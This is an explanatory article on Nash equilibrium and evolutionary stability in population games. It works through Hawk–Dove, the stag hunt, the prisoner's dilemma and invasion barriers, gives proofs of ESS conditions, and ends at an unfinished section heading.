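# Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability: when a population with fixed strategies resists invaders

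## Games played by populations with fixed strategies

In a Nash equilibrium, no player in a game can gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. The American mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in 1950, and economists have mostly used it to work out what rational, well-informed people will do. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed from the early 1970s, applies the same idea to players that do not reason. Each member of a large population carries one strategy, inherited from a parent or copied from a neighbour, and the strategies whose carriers do well become more common.

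Nash's condition concerns one player who deviates alone. In an invasion, a small share of the population plays the same new strategy, so the invaders meet each other as well as everyone else. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if it withstands such an invasion, and only some Nash equilibria do.

### Payoffs, pairs and populations

The basic model is a symmetric two-player game. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) defines this as a game in which both players choose from the same strategies, and a player's payoff depends only on the two strategies chosen, not on which player they are. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, but a sale is not, because the buyer and seller choose from different options. A table with one entry for each pair of strategies describes the whole game, and u(x, y) is the expected payoff of playing x against an opponent who plays y.

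In biology the payoff is reproductive success relative to some baseline, so a payoff of −1 means one fewer offspring than the animal would otherwise have had. The baseline can be anything, because only differences between payoffs affect which strategy becomes more common. The payoff can also be the rate at which a strategy is copied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), the "evolution" in the name may be cultural, meaning a change in beliefs and norms over time. Sandholm notes that natural selection and the imitation of successful opponents sometimes lead to the same equations.

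Individuals meet in random pairs in a population so large that one member does not affect the mix. The chance of meeting a given type then equals that type's share. Suppose nine tenths of the population play x and one tenth play m. Someone who plays x earns, on average, 0.9 × u(x, x) + 0.1 × u(x, m), and someone who plays m earns 0.9 × u(m, x) + 0.1 × u(m, m). How well a strategy does thus depends on how common each strategy is, which biologists call frequency dependence. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, call the strategy that almost everyone follows the resident and a rare alternative the mutant. A mutant need not differ genetically, and can be an immigrant with different habits or a person with a new idea. Random meeting is a restrictive assumption because many animals mostly meet their relatives and neighbours, which changes the average payoffs.

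A pure strategy is a single action, while a mixed strategy picks among actions with fixed probabilities, such as fighting in half of all contests. In a population, this can mean that every individual randomises, or that half the individuals always fight and the other half never do. In either case, an individual paired with a random opponent has a one-in-two chance of meeting one that fights, so its average payoff is the same and one calculation serves for both.

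### Nash equilibrium, for players and for populations

The general definition covers any finite number of players, each with a finite number of pure strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium point as a combination of strategies, one for each player, pure or mixed, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others, meaning that it yields the highest payoff available against them.

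Nash also gave an equivalent condition that is easier to use. In equilibrium, each player uses only actions that are best replies. The payoff of a mixed strategy is the weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so putting any weight on a worse action lowers the average below the best available payoff. All the actions a player uses therefore have the same payoff. To find an equilibrium, one sets these payoffs equal, solves for the probabilities, and checks that no unused action has a higher payoff.

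Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided that players may mix their actions at random. Nash's proof starts with any combination of strategies and adjusts it. Each player adds weight to every action that would beat the player's current payoff, in proportion to the margin, then scales all the weights down so that they again sum to one. Because this rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one combination unchanged. That combination must be an equilibrium. Among the actions a player uses, at least one does no better than the player's average, so it gains no weight. If any other action gained weight, the scaling would shrink this one's share and change the combination. Since the combination does not change, no action beats the current payoff. Nash also showed that every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use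 the same strategy, which is the kind that matters for a single population whose members cannot tell each other apart.

For such a population the definition takes two forms. If everyone plays x, then almost every opponent plays x as well, and the population is in Nash equilibrium when x is a best reply to itself:

u(x, x) ≥ u(m, x) for every strategy m.

The equilibrium is strict if the left side is larger for every m other than x, so that any deviation lowers the payoff. A population of several pure types is in Nash equilibrium when every type in use is a best reply to the mix, meaning that no type would earn a higher payoff against it. Sandholm observes that, under random pairing, the equilibrium proportions are the same whether individuals play a mixed strategy or the population is a mix of pure types. For example, if "half Hawk, half Dove" is a best reply to itself as a mixed strategy,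 then a population of half Hawks and half Doves is also in equilibrium.

### Nash's population without reasoning

Nash's doctoral thesis, which Princeton accepted in May 1950, ends with two interpretations of equilibrium that appear in none of his other publications. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), a Nobel seminar held in his honour, discusses both. The first supposes that rational players who know the whole game play it once. Nash called it "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation", but it became the textbook account. The second, which he named the "mass-action" interpretation, concerns populations. Here he thought it "unnecessary to assume that the participants have full knowledge" of the game or any capacity for complex reasoning.

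The argument assumes that each position in the game has its own population, that each round of play draws one member at random from every population, and that each pure strategy has a stable frequency within its population. Participants learn from experience which pure strategies give the highest payoffs and come to use only those. The frequencies then put weight only on best replies, which is Nash's condition for an equilibrium. The mixed strategy describes the average behaviour of a population, and no individual needs to randomize.

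In *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*, Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011) examine the economist Peyton Young's view that Nash anticipated evolutionary game theory. They point out that Nash was not explicit about any selection process that would carry a population to equilibrium, and that he expected only an approximate equilibrium in practice. They also show that the match between a mixed strategy and a population of fixed strategies is slightly inexact in any finite population, because individuals never meet themselves. In a group of ten with five members of each type, for example, an individual can meet four of its own type and five of the other.

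Nash's participants know the payoff of every available strategy and can switch to any of them, unlike animals with inherited behaviour. At the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, the Swedish economist Jörgen Weibull showed that if individuals only inherit or imitate strategies, a strategy that nobody uses stays unused until a mutant introduces it, however high its payoff would be. The population's mix of strategies can therefore stay constant without being a Nash equilibrium.

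### The puzzle of limited fighting

Biologists came to this subject by studying animal fights. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tried to explain why animals of the same species so rarely do each other serious harm when they fight. In many species of snake, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but hold back when a rival turns and exposes its flank. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. This is puzzling because a male who wins gains mates, rank or territory and passes on more of his genes than the loser, so natural selection would seem to favour deadly weapons and fights to the death.

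The accepted explanation for restraint in animal fights was that it preserves the species. Maynard Smith and Price objected that this appears to rely on group selection (selection between groups of animals instead of individuals), which they thought effective only in rather special circumstances. If restraint is as widespread as it seems, it should benefit the individual that shows it. They compared five rules of fighting in a computer simulation and concluded that limited fighting, combined with a readiness to retaliate, does better than all-out aggression.

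The idea about retaliation was Price's. Leimar and McNamara trace it to a manuscript on antlers that he submitted to *Nature* in 1968, and they suspect that Cold War thinking about deterrence inspired it. *Nature* rejected the manuscript as too long, but John Maynard Smith, the British biologist who had refereed it, was impressed and took up the subject. In a later interview, Maynard Smith described Price's argument as entirely verbal and claimed the game theory and the definition of evolutionary stability as his own contribution. According to the account Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein prepared for the 1994 seminar, neither man at first saw how close that definition was to Nash's.

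### Three games

The best-known model of animal fighting is the Hawk–Dove game. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) describes it as a later, one-move simplification of the five-rule simulation, and *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (Van Cleve, 2023) dates it to a 1976 article by Maynard Smith. Many accounts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia's, place the game in the 1973 paper, an attribution that Leimar and McNamara correct.

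Two animals contest a prize worth 2. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its payoff by 4. A Dove makes a show of strength but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured, so each has an expected payoff of (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the prize, and the Dove gets nothing but is unhurt. Two Doves split the prize.

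| Row player's payoff | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is a best reply to itself. A Hawk among Doves would earn 2 while the Doves earn 1, and a Dove among Hawks would earn 0 while the Hawks lose 1. If a share p of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk expects −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p and a Dove expects 1 − p. These payoffs are equal when p is one half. In general, the equilibrium share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, so more severe injuries mean fewer fights. Two players can also be in equilibrium with one playing Hawk and the other Dove, but they would need a way to decide who plays which, and members of a single, uniform population have none.

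The half-and-half mix can mean either that half the animals always fight or that every animal fights in half its contests. Maynard Smith and Price had already reached a similar conclusion in 1973 for contests in which neither side can injure the other and the more persistent one wins. No fixed degree of persistence is stable in these contests, because an animal willing to hold out slightly longer than the rest would do better. They found that a particular spread of persistence is stable, either between individuals or in each individual's behaviour from one contest to the next.

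In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. A shared stag is worth 4 to each of them and a hare is worth 3. Whoever goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

| Row player's payoff | against Stag | against Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, both pure strategies are strict equilibria. A player who switches to hare among stag hunters gets 3 instead of 4, and one who switches to stag among hare hunters gets 0 instead of 3. There is also a third equilibrium, where the two strategies have equal payoffs. If a share q of the population hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4q on average and hunting hare always yields 3, so q must be three quarters. Everyone would be better off if all hunted stag, but hare is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what the other hunter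 will do. Against an opponent equally likely to do either, stag yields 2 on average and hare yields 3.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of cooperation that benefits others but reduces one's own payoff. With the payoffs below, cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, while defecting changes neither.

| Row player's payoff | against Cooperate | against Defect |
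|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

A defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator would against any opponent. Defection is therefore the only best reply to every strategy, and a population of defectors is the only Nash equilibrium, a strict one. Van Cleve points out that the prisoner's dilemma differs from Hawk–Dove only in the order of the two worst results, if Dove counts as the cooperative choice. In both games the best result is to be uncooperative towards a cooperator, and mutual cooperation comes next. In the prisoner's dilemma the worst result is to cooperate with a defector, while in Hawk–Dove it is for neither player to cooperate. Because of this difference, the equilibrium of Hawk–Dove includes cooperative behaviour and that of the prisoner's dilemma does not.

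In both games, the population ends up with a lower average payoff than it could have. Everyone gets 0 when all defect, compared with 2 if all cooperated, and each animal averages one half in the mix of Hawks and Doves, compared with 1 in a population of Doves. So an equilibrium among individuals cannot be assumed to benefit the species. The older explanation of harmless fights made that assumption, which Maynard Smith and Price had found inadequate.

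## What Nash equilibrium guarantees in a population

A short formula captures the difference between a lone deviator and an invading group.

### The payoff gap

Suppose a share e of a large population plays a mutant strategy m, and the rest play the resident strategy s. Under random pairing, a resident earns (1 − e)u(s, s) + e·u(s, m) on average, and a mutant earns (1 − e)u(m, s) + e·u(m, m). Subtracting the mutant's payoff from the resident's, and grouping the terms by opponent, gives the payoff gap:

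(1 − e)[u(s, s) − u(m, s)] + e[u(s, m) − u(m, m)]

The first bracket is the resident's advantage over the mutant when the opponent is a resident, and the second is its advantage when the opponent is a mutant. If 1% of the population are mutants, the first bracket counts 99 times as much as the second. According to Cressman and Apaloo's handbook chapter *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2016), if individuals reproduce at a rate equal to their payoff, the mutants' share falls at a rate of e(1 − e) times the gap, so mutants spread when the gap is negative.

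Nash's condition, u(s, s) ≥ u(m, s), means that the first bracket is not negative, but it puts no limit on the second. As e rises from 0 to 1, the gap changes linearly from the value of the first bracket to the value of the second. In a Nash equilibrium, the gap starts at zero or above, but it may fall below zero immediately, at some larger e, or never.

### Why a resistant strategy must be an equilibrium

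If s is not a Nash equilibrium, some mutant earns more against a resident than residents earn against each other. Let d be the difference, so that the first bracket is −d, and let b be the second bracket. The gap is then −(1 − e)d + eb.

If b is zero or negative, the gap is negative and the mutants gain at every share below 1. The textbook *Networks, Crowds, and Markets* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) has an example in which beetles compete for food in pairs. Two small beetles earn 5 each and two large ones earn 3 each. When the sizes differ, the large beetle earns 8 and the small one earns 1. For large mutants among small residents, d is 3 and b is −2, so the gap is −3 + e, which is always negative.

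If b is positive, the gap is negative whenever e is less than d/(d + b). This threshold is always above zero, so a small enough group of mutants always gains. For example, when Hawks invade Doves with the payoffs from the previous section, d and b are both 1, so Hawks do better than Doves until they make up half of the population.

Any strategy that resists every small group of mutants must be a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that if a better strategy exists, a mutant playing it appears. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, makes a similar argument about people who learn. If their behaviour settled on something other than an equilibrium, at least one person could do better by switching strategies while everyone else kept theirs. That person should eventually discover this, provided they could think of the better strategy.

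To check whether a strategy passes this test, we only need to compare its payoff with that of each pure strategy. A mixed mutant's payoff is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies it mixes, so it can't exceed the best of them.

### Why there is always a candidate

Every symmetric game with finitely many strategies has at least one symmetric Nash equilibrium. This is easy to show for two strategies, A and B. If B does at least as well as A when everyone plays B, then all-B is an equilibrium. If A does at least as well as B when everyone plays A, then all-A is an equilibrium. Otherwise, as in Hawk–Dove, each strategy does better than the other when it is rare, so the difference between their payoffs changes sign as A's share rises from 0 to 1. Because the difference changes continuously, it must be zero at some share in between, and that mix is an equilibrium.

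For more strategies, Nash reused the adjustment from the general existence proof, in which each player adds weight to any action that beats the player's current average and then rescales. If two players in a symmetric game start with the same mix, they face the same payoffs and make the same adjustment, so their new mixes also match. The average of two pairs of matching mixes is another such pair, so the set of these pairs has no holes, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves at least one of them unchanged.

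The Hawk–Dove game illustrates this adjustment. When a fifth of the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns 1.4 and a Dove 0.8, and the average is 0.92. Hawk earns 0.48 more than the average, so its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.68. Dove earns less than the average, so its weight stays at 0.8. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives about 0.46 for Hawk and 0.54 for Dove. When the population is half Hawks and half Doves, both strategies earn 0.5 and their shares don't change.

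A game that is guaranteed to have a certain kind of equilibrium need not have a stable one of that kind. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a class of symmetric two-player games in which no strategy that uses every action is evolutionarily stable, even after small changes to the payoffs.

### An equilibrium that any group can invade

The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a very simple game to show that Nash equilibrium is not enough.

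| Row player's payoff | against S1 | against S2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 | 1 |
| S2 | 1 | 1 |

If everyone plays S2, a lone S1 player earns 1, the same as everyone else. Nobody gains by deviating, so all-S2 is a Nash equilibrium. If a share e of the population plays S1 instead, the S2 residents still earn 1 against any opponent. The S1 mutants earn 1 against residents and 2 against each other, so they average (1 − e) + 2e = 1 + e. The mutants therefore earn e more than the residents at any share.

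Nash knew of this possibility. One of the sample games in the 1951 paper is the same game with 1 subtracted from every payoff, and Nash called its second equilibrium "an example of instability" without further discussion. The definition of Nash equilibrium allows S2 because it holds everyone else's strategy fixed, while an S1 player gains when other people also switch to S1. An evolutionarily stable strategy must also have a positive second bracket whenever the first is zero, which rules out S2.

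The invasion starts slowly because the mutants' advantage equals their share of the population. If payoffs are growth rates per generation, S1 players take about 500 generations to grow from 0.1% to 0.2% of the population, but only about six to grow from 10% to 20%. At the start, chance can affect their numbers more than the difference in payoffs does.

In the same game, a population of all S1 resists S2 mutants at any share e below 1. Residents earn 2 against each other, mutants earn 1 against residents, and both earn 1 against a mutant, so residents earn 1 − e more than mutants on average. A population of all S2 also satisfies Nash's condition, but S1 mutants can invade it at any share.

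### What strictness adds

In a strict equilibrium, the first bracket is positive for every mutant, so residents do better than mutants when mutants are rare enough. If the second bracket is zero or positive, residents do better at every mutant share. If it is negative, the gap falls to zero at a mutant share of a/(a + c), called the invasion barrier, where a is the first bracket and c is the absolute value of the second.

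In a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, the two strict equilibria have different barriers. In a population of stag hunters with a share e of Hare mutants, the residents earn 4(1 − e) and the mutants earn 3, so the residents do better as long as the mutants make up less than a quarter of the population. In a population of hare hunters with a share e of Stag mutants, the residents earn 3 and the mutants earn 4e, so the residents do better as long as the mutants make up less than three quarters. At either barrier, the population mix matches the game's mixed equilibrium of three quarters Stag and one quarter Hare.

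With these payoffs, the better equilibrium, all-Stag, is easier to invade than all-Hare. Sandholm gives the mixed equilibrium for any payoffs, and the barriers follow from it. All-Hare resists any share of stag hunters below the value of a hare divided by the value of a shared stag, and all-Stag resists any share of hare hunters below one minus that ratio. All-Stag therefore has the larger barrier whenever a shared stag is worth more than two hares. If a shared stag were worth 30 instead of 4, for example, all-Stag would resist any group of Hare mutants smaller than 90% of the population.

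The barrier can also fall to zero while the equilibrium remains. Easley and Kleinberg change the game so that someone who hunts hare while the other player hunts stag earns 4, because there is less competition for hares. All-Stag is still a Nash equilibrium, but no longer a strict one, since a lone deviator earns the same 4 as everyone else. A share e of Hare mutants earns 4 − e on average against the residents' 4 − 4e, so a mutant group of any size can invade. If the lone hare hunter earns 3.5, halfway between the payoffs in the two versions, the barrier is one seventh.

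Rational players have a similar margin. In an example of Mailath's, a team's output depends on whoever works least. A worker who makes little effort always earns 3, while one who works hard earns 5 if everyone else does too and 0 otherwise. Working hard remains the best choice for a worker who thinks there is up to a 40% chance that someone else will make little effort. This margin is calculated in the same way as the invasion barrier, with a probability in place of the share of mutants.

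Strict equilibria also tolerate errors in the payoffs, which matters because biologists can rarely measure payoffs precisely. The resident strategy's margin is the smallest amount by which it beats any alternative. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) proves that if every payoff changes by less than a quarter of this margin, the resident strategy remains the only best reply, both in the uniform population and in all populations close to it. Even if the resident's payoff falls and a rival's rises, more than half of the margin is left. For all-Stag the margin is 1, so Stag remains the only best reply when payoffs change by less than 0.25.

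A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because a mutant that uses only one of the equilibrium's actions earns as much against residents as they earn against each other, which makes the first bracket zero. In the stag hunt, suppose residents each hunt stag three quarters of the time. They earn 3.75 against a Stag mutant, while two Stag mutants earn 4 each against each other. They earn 0.75 against a Hare mutant, while two Hare mutants earn 3 each. Either mutant can therefore invade. The half-and-half mix in Hawk–Dove also ties with every mutant, but it resists them all because the second bracket is positive.

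### How far the guarantee goes

If a population is in Nash equilibrium, no individual would earn more by switching to another strategy in the game, as long as the payoffs and everyone else's strategies stay the same.

The guarantee covers only a single individual who deviates in a population too large for one deviator to change what the others meet, as it would in a small group. The payoffs must also stay the same, because a change in them can remove the equilibrium. If the prize in Hawk–Dove rose from 2 to 6 while an injury still cost 4, two Hawks would earn 1 each on average, and a Dove that met a Hawk would still get nothing. Hawk would then be a strict equilibrium, and the half-and-half mix would no longer be an equilibrium.

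The comparison also covers only the strategies that the model includes. In Easley and Kleinberg's example of trees competing for sunlight, a forest of tall trees is in equilibrium if trees can only be short or tall, because a short tree would stand in the shade. In a real forest, a tree could grow taller still, and would benefit until the burden of the extra height outweighed the value of the extra light.

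Everyone else must carry on as before because the best reply can change with the mix of strategies.

An equilibrium can be very secure and still leave everyone worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, no number of cooperators can invade a population of defectors under random pairing, but a single defector can invade a population of cooperators. As defectors spread, the average payoff in the population is 2 − 2e, where e is their share, so it falls steadily from 2 to 0 even though defectors always do better than cooperators. Kuhn and colleagues report that Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, devised the game in 1950 for a seminar that a psychologist had requested, partly to show that equilibria can be socially undesirable.

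Easley and Kleinberg explain that this is consistent with natural selection because selection favours the fitter individuals in a given environment, but each individual's environment includes all the others. As large beetles become more common, competition for food gets harsher for every beetle, and average fitness drops from 5 to 3.

Turner and Chao estimated payoffs from measurements of a virus that infects bacteria and a variant of it. The original virus makes the products it needs to replicate, and the variant exploits those products. They set the original's payoff among its own kind at 1. When the two were paired, the variant earned 1.99 and the original earned 0.65. Two variants earned 0.83 each. The variant can therefore invade at any share of the population, but a population made up entirely of variants does 17% worse than one made up entirely of the original. These figures are approximate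 because other factors, such as population density, also affect how well the viruses replicate.

**Uniqueness.** A game may have many equilibria. In another of Nash's examples, each player's choice affects only the other player's payoff, as when each can do the other a favour at no loss to themselves. Nobody can gain by changing their own choice, so every combination of strategies is an equilibrium. Each member of a population earns 1 if everyone does the favour and 0 if nobody does. Mailath contrasts this with the standard economic model of competitive markets, in which different equilibria nearly always share properties such as efficiency. The equilibria of a game often differ greatly, so it matters which one a population is in.

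Nash's condition gives no protection against mutants that tie with the residents, as S1 does in a population of S2. A strict equilibrium does, but only while the mutants' share of the population stays below the barrier, which can be very low. Suppose residents earn 0.1 more than mutants against a resident, but mutants earn 5 more than residents against a mutant. The equilibrium is strict, yet a group of mutants making up 2% of the population can invade. Evolutionarily stable strategies also resist mutants only up to a critical frequency, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes.

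Nash's condition describes a population that is already in equilibrium. Whether a population that starts elsewhere reaches equilibrium depends on how strategies spread. Mailath points out that a game having only one equilibrium is not by itself a reason to expect people to play it, because the equilibrium strategies may be riskier than a cautious alternative.

When a game has several equilibria, the barrier that keeps out harmful mutants can also keep out beneficial ones. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, concludes that a population of hare hunters cannot become one of stag hunters if strategies simply spread according to their payoffs. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hare has the higher payoff, so the few who try stag become rarer. With the payoffs above, stag hunting spreads only once more than three quarters of the population hunt stag.

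## Evolutionary stability: the second condition

A population at a Nash equilibrium can still be invaded by a mutant that does as well as the residents against residents and better than them against other mutants, as S1 does in a population of S2. Maynard Smith and Price ruled out this kind of invasion by adding a condition for ties.

### The definition

A strategy s is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if two conditions hold for every other strategy m, pure or mixed:

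1. u(s, s) ≥ u(m, s)
2. if u(s, s) = u(m, s), then u(s, m) > u(m, m)

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) calls these the equilibrium condition and the stability condition. The equilibrium condition is Nash's. The stability condition applies only when a mutant earns as much as a resident against residents, and it requires the resident to earn more than the mutant against mutants.

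Both conditions come from the payoff gap between residents and a share e of mutants:

(1 − e)[u(s, s) − u(m, s)] + e[u(s, m) − u(m, m)]

While mutants are rare, the sign of the first bracket determines who does better, unless that bracket is zero. If it is zero, the gap is e[u(s, m) − u(m, m)], and the sign of the second bracket determines who does better. So s satisfies both conditions exactly when every mutant does worse than the residents while it is rare enough. Many later authors use that statement as the definition and derive the two conditions from it. Weibull's textbook *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995) traces this version to a 1978 article by Taylor and Jonker.

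Maynard Smith and Price defined an ESS first in words and then in symbols. In words, an ESS is a strategy for which, once most of the population has adopted it, there is no mutant strategy "that would give higher reproductive fitness". This definition allows ties, but the one in symbols does not, and they gave a biological reason for the difference. A mutant that ties with the residents can become more common by genetic drift, meaning chance variation in who reproduces, until mutants often meet each other. Their payoffs against each other then matter.

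The two versions classify one strategy in the same paper differently. In the computer simulation, a "Retaliator" fights by harmless means but hits back if its opponent turns dangerous. A "Mouse" never turns dangerous and runs away from an opponent that does. When these two types meet each other or their own kind, neither starts a dangerous fight, so the average payoff is always 29.0. The paper calls Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy does better against it than it does against itself. But Mouse does as well as Retaliator against both types, so Retaliator fails the stability condition. Biologists now call such a strategy neutrally stable, meaning that no rare mutant does better than it, but some may do equally well indefinitely.

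### Strict equilibria, ESSs and Nash equilibria

Every strict Nash equilibrium is an ESS, and every ESS is a Nash equilibrium. In a strict equilibrium, u(s, s) is larger than u(m, s) for every mutant m, so the equilibrium condition holds and the stability condition, which applies only when the two payoffs are equal, is not needed. An ESS is a Nash equilibrium because its definition includes Nash's condition.

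A Nash equilibrium need not be an ESS, and an ESS need not be a strict equilibrium. All-S2 is a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS. The half-Hawk strategy in Hawk–Dove is an ESS but not a strict equilibrium, because no mixed equilibrium is strict. Even a pure ESS need not be strict. Suppose A and B both earn 2 against A, while against B, A earns 1 and B earns 0. B mutants earn the same as A residents against A but 1 less against B, so they can't invade. A mutant that plays B with probability q > 0 also earns the same as a resident against A, but it earns q² less than a resident against other such mutants, so it can't invade either.

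Rare mutants disappear faster at a strict equilibrium than at an ESS that depends on the stability condition. In the example just given, the residents' payoff advantage over B mutants equals the mutants' share of the population. If payoffs are growth rates per generation, B's share takes about 100 generations to fall from 1% to 0.5%. If B earned 1 less than the residents against every opponent, the same fall would take less than one generation.

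Testing only pure mutants is enough to establish the equilibrium condition but not the stability condition. Ganzfried (2018), *Optimization-Based Algorithm for Evolutionarily Stable Strategies against Pure Mutations*, gives a game that demonstrates this.

| Row player's payoff | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Every strategy earns 2 against A. In a population of A players, B mutants earn 0 against each other and a resident earns 1 against them, so A resists B. It resists C for the same reason. But a mutant that plays B half the time and C half the time earns 2 on average against another such mutant, because half of their meetings pair B with C, and each player then earns 4. A resident earns only 1 against this mutant, so the mutant invades at any share of the population. A is therefore not an ESS, even though it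 resists each pure mutant. This cannot happen with only two actions, so testing the pure mutants is enough in that case.

### Hawk–Dove in full

As before, Hawk earns −1 against Hawk and 2 against Dove, while Dove earns 0 against Hawk and 1 against Dove. If residents play Hawk half the time, both actions earn an average of 0.5 against them. Every mutant therefore does exactly as well against residents as residents do, so the equilibrium condition holds.

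Now take a mutant that plays Hawk with probability p. A resident earns −0.5 on average against a Hawk and 1.5 against a Dove, so against this mutant it earns

−0.5p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 2p.

Two of the mutants both play Hawk with probability p², both play Dove with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise play one of each. A mutant's average payoff against its own kind is therefore

−p² + 2p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p².

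The resident's advantage is 0.5 − 2p + 2p², which equals 2(1/2 − p)². This is positive unless p is one half, when the mutant and resident strategies are the same, so the half-Hawk strategy is an ESS. *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Conitzer, 2018) derives the same expression from the same payoffs.

Pure Hawk and pure Dove mutants each earn 0.5 less against their own kind than a resident earns against them. Hawk mutants earn −1 against each other, while a resident earns −0.5 against them because it backs down half the time. Dove mutants earn 1 against each other, while a resident earns 1.5 against them because it takes the whole prize half the time. For a mutant that plays Hawk 60% of the time, the difference is only 0.02.

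The square appears because mutants shift the population in the direction that puts them at a disadvantage. If a share e of the population are mutants that play Hawk with probability p above one half, the frequency of Hawk rises by e(p − 1/2). Hawk then earns less than Dove by twice that amount. The mutants play Hawk more often than the residents do, by p − 1/2, so on average they earn 2e(p − 1/2)² less. Mutants that play Hawk too rarely also lose, because Dove then earns less than Hawk. For a prize worth v and an injury that lowers payoff by c, the resident's advantage against a mutant is (c/2)(v/c − p)², so selection against a given departure from the equilibrium is stronger when c is larger.

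Maynard Smith and Price needed the formal definition for contests of persistence, where every mutant also ties. The winner gets a prize worth v, and both animals bear a cost set by how long the less persistent one holds out. In the stable mixture, an animal's chance of holding out beyond a cost of x is exp(−x/v). Against such residents, every fixed level of persistence earns 0. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, checked the stability condition for a mutant that always holds out to a cost of m. A resident earns 2v·exp(−m/v) − v against this mutant, and the mutant earns v/2 − m against its own kind. The resident's advantage is positive for every m, with a minimum of about 0.19v when m is about 0.69v.

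Mutants that vary their persistence lose too. The resident's advantage is the squared difference between a mutant's and a resident's chance of still holding out, summed over all levels of cost. It is zero only if the two strategies are the same.

### One barrier against every mutant

By definition, an ESS has an invasion barrier against each mutant. But there are infinitely many mixed strategies, and infinitely many positive barriers can come as close to zero as one likes. That would make the protection doubtful in any real population. In a population of 1,000, for example, one individual is already a share of 0.1%, so a barrier lower than that would be useless. In a game with finitely many actions, the problem doesn't arise. Weibull proves that the following three statements are equivalent, a result he credits largely to work that Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund published in 1979:

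- s is an ESS.
- s has a uniform invasion barrier, meaning a single share above zero below which every mutant does worse than the residents.
- s is locally superior, meaning that u(s, x) > u(x, x) for every strategy x that is close to s but different from it.

In the definition of local superiority, x can stand for the mix of actions in a population that has moved slightly away from s. Then u(x, x) is the population's average payoff, and someone who plays s does better than average. This is why an ESS is stable under the replicator equation, the standard model of how the share of each action changes over time.

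The proof that every ESS s has a uniform barrier starts with the mutants that never use at least one of the actions in s. Any other mutant m plays some such mutant z with probability k and s the rest of the time. A group of m mutants with share e produces the same mix of actions as a group of z mutants with share ke. Against that mix, the payoff gap between residents and m is k times the gap between residents and z, so the two gaps have the same sign. The barrier against m is therefore the barrier against z divided by k, or 1 if that is smaller. This can't be lower than the barrier against z, so only the mutants like z need checking. They form a closed and bounded set, and the barrier changes continuously across it, so one of them has the lowest barrier, which is positive because every barrier is positive.

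In the stag hunt, all-Stag has a barrier of one quarter against pure Hare mutants, and this is also its uniform barrier. Mutants that hunt hare only half the time, for example, face a higher barrier of one half.

Local superiority follows from the uniform barrier. Any x close enough to s is a mix of s and a share e of some mutant strategy z, with e below the barrier. In that mix s earns more than z, so it also earns more than u(x, x), which is a weighted average of what s and z earn.

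Conversely, suppose that s is locally superior and a very small share of any mutant m enters. The resulting mix is close to s, so s earns more than the average of s and m, and hence more than m, which is the condition for an ESS.

Every step uses the fact that a mixture's payoff is the average of the payoffs of its parts, and the step to a uniform barrier also uses the finite number of actions. Cressman and Apaloo point out that the equivalence between an ESS and local superiority depends on these properties. It can fail, for example, when two partners each choose any effort between 0 and 1, and someone who makes effort x with a partner who makes effort y earns xy − x⁴. If everyone makes no effort, all earn 0, and a lone mutant with effort y earns −y⁴, so zero effort is a strict equilibrium. But two mutants who meet earn y² − y⁴ each, so the residents do better only while the mutants' share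 is below y². This barrier is 1% against an effort of 0.1 and 0.01% against an effort of 0.01, so no single positive barrier works against all mutants. Zero effort isn't locally superior either, because members of a population that makes a small effort earn more than someone who makes none.

In 1985 B. Thomas proposed a stronger definition, which drops the words "if u(s, s) = u(m, s)" from the stability condition. The resident must then do better against every mutant than that mutant does against its own kind, whether or not the two tie against residents. The first bracket in the payoff gap is then zero or positive and the second is positive, so under random meeting residents do better than any single type of mutant, however numerous it is, whereas the usual definition covers only rare mutants. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets this standard, and so does the half-Hawk strategy. Neither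 pure strategy in the stag hunt does, although both are strict equilibria, because two mutants of either kind do better with each other than a resident does with one of them.

### Games with no ESS, one or several

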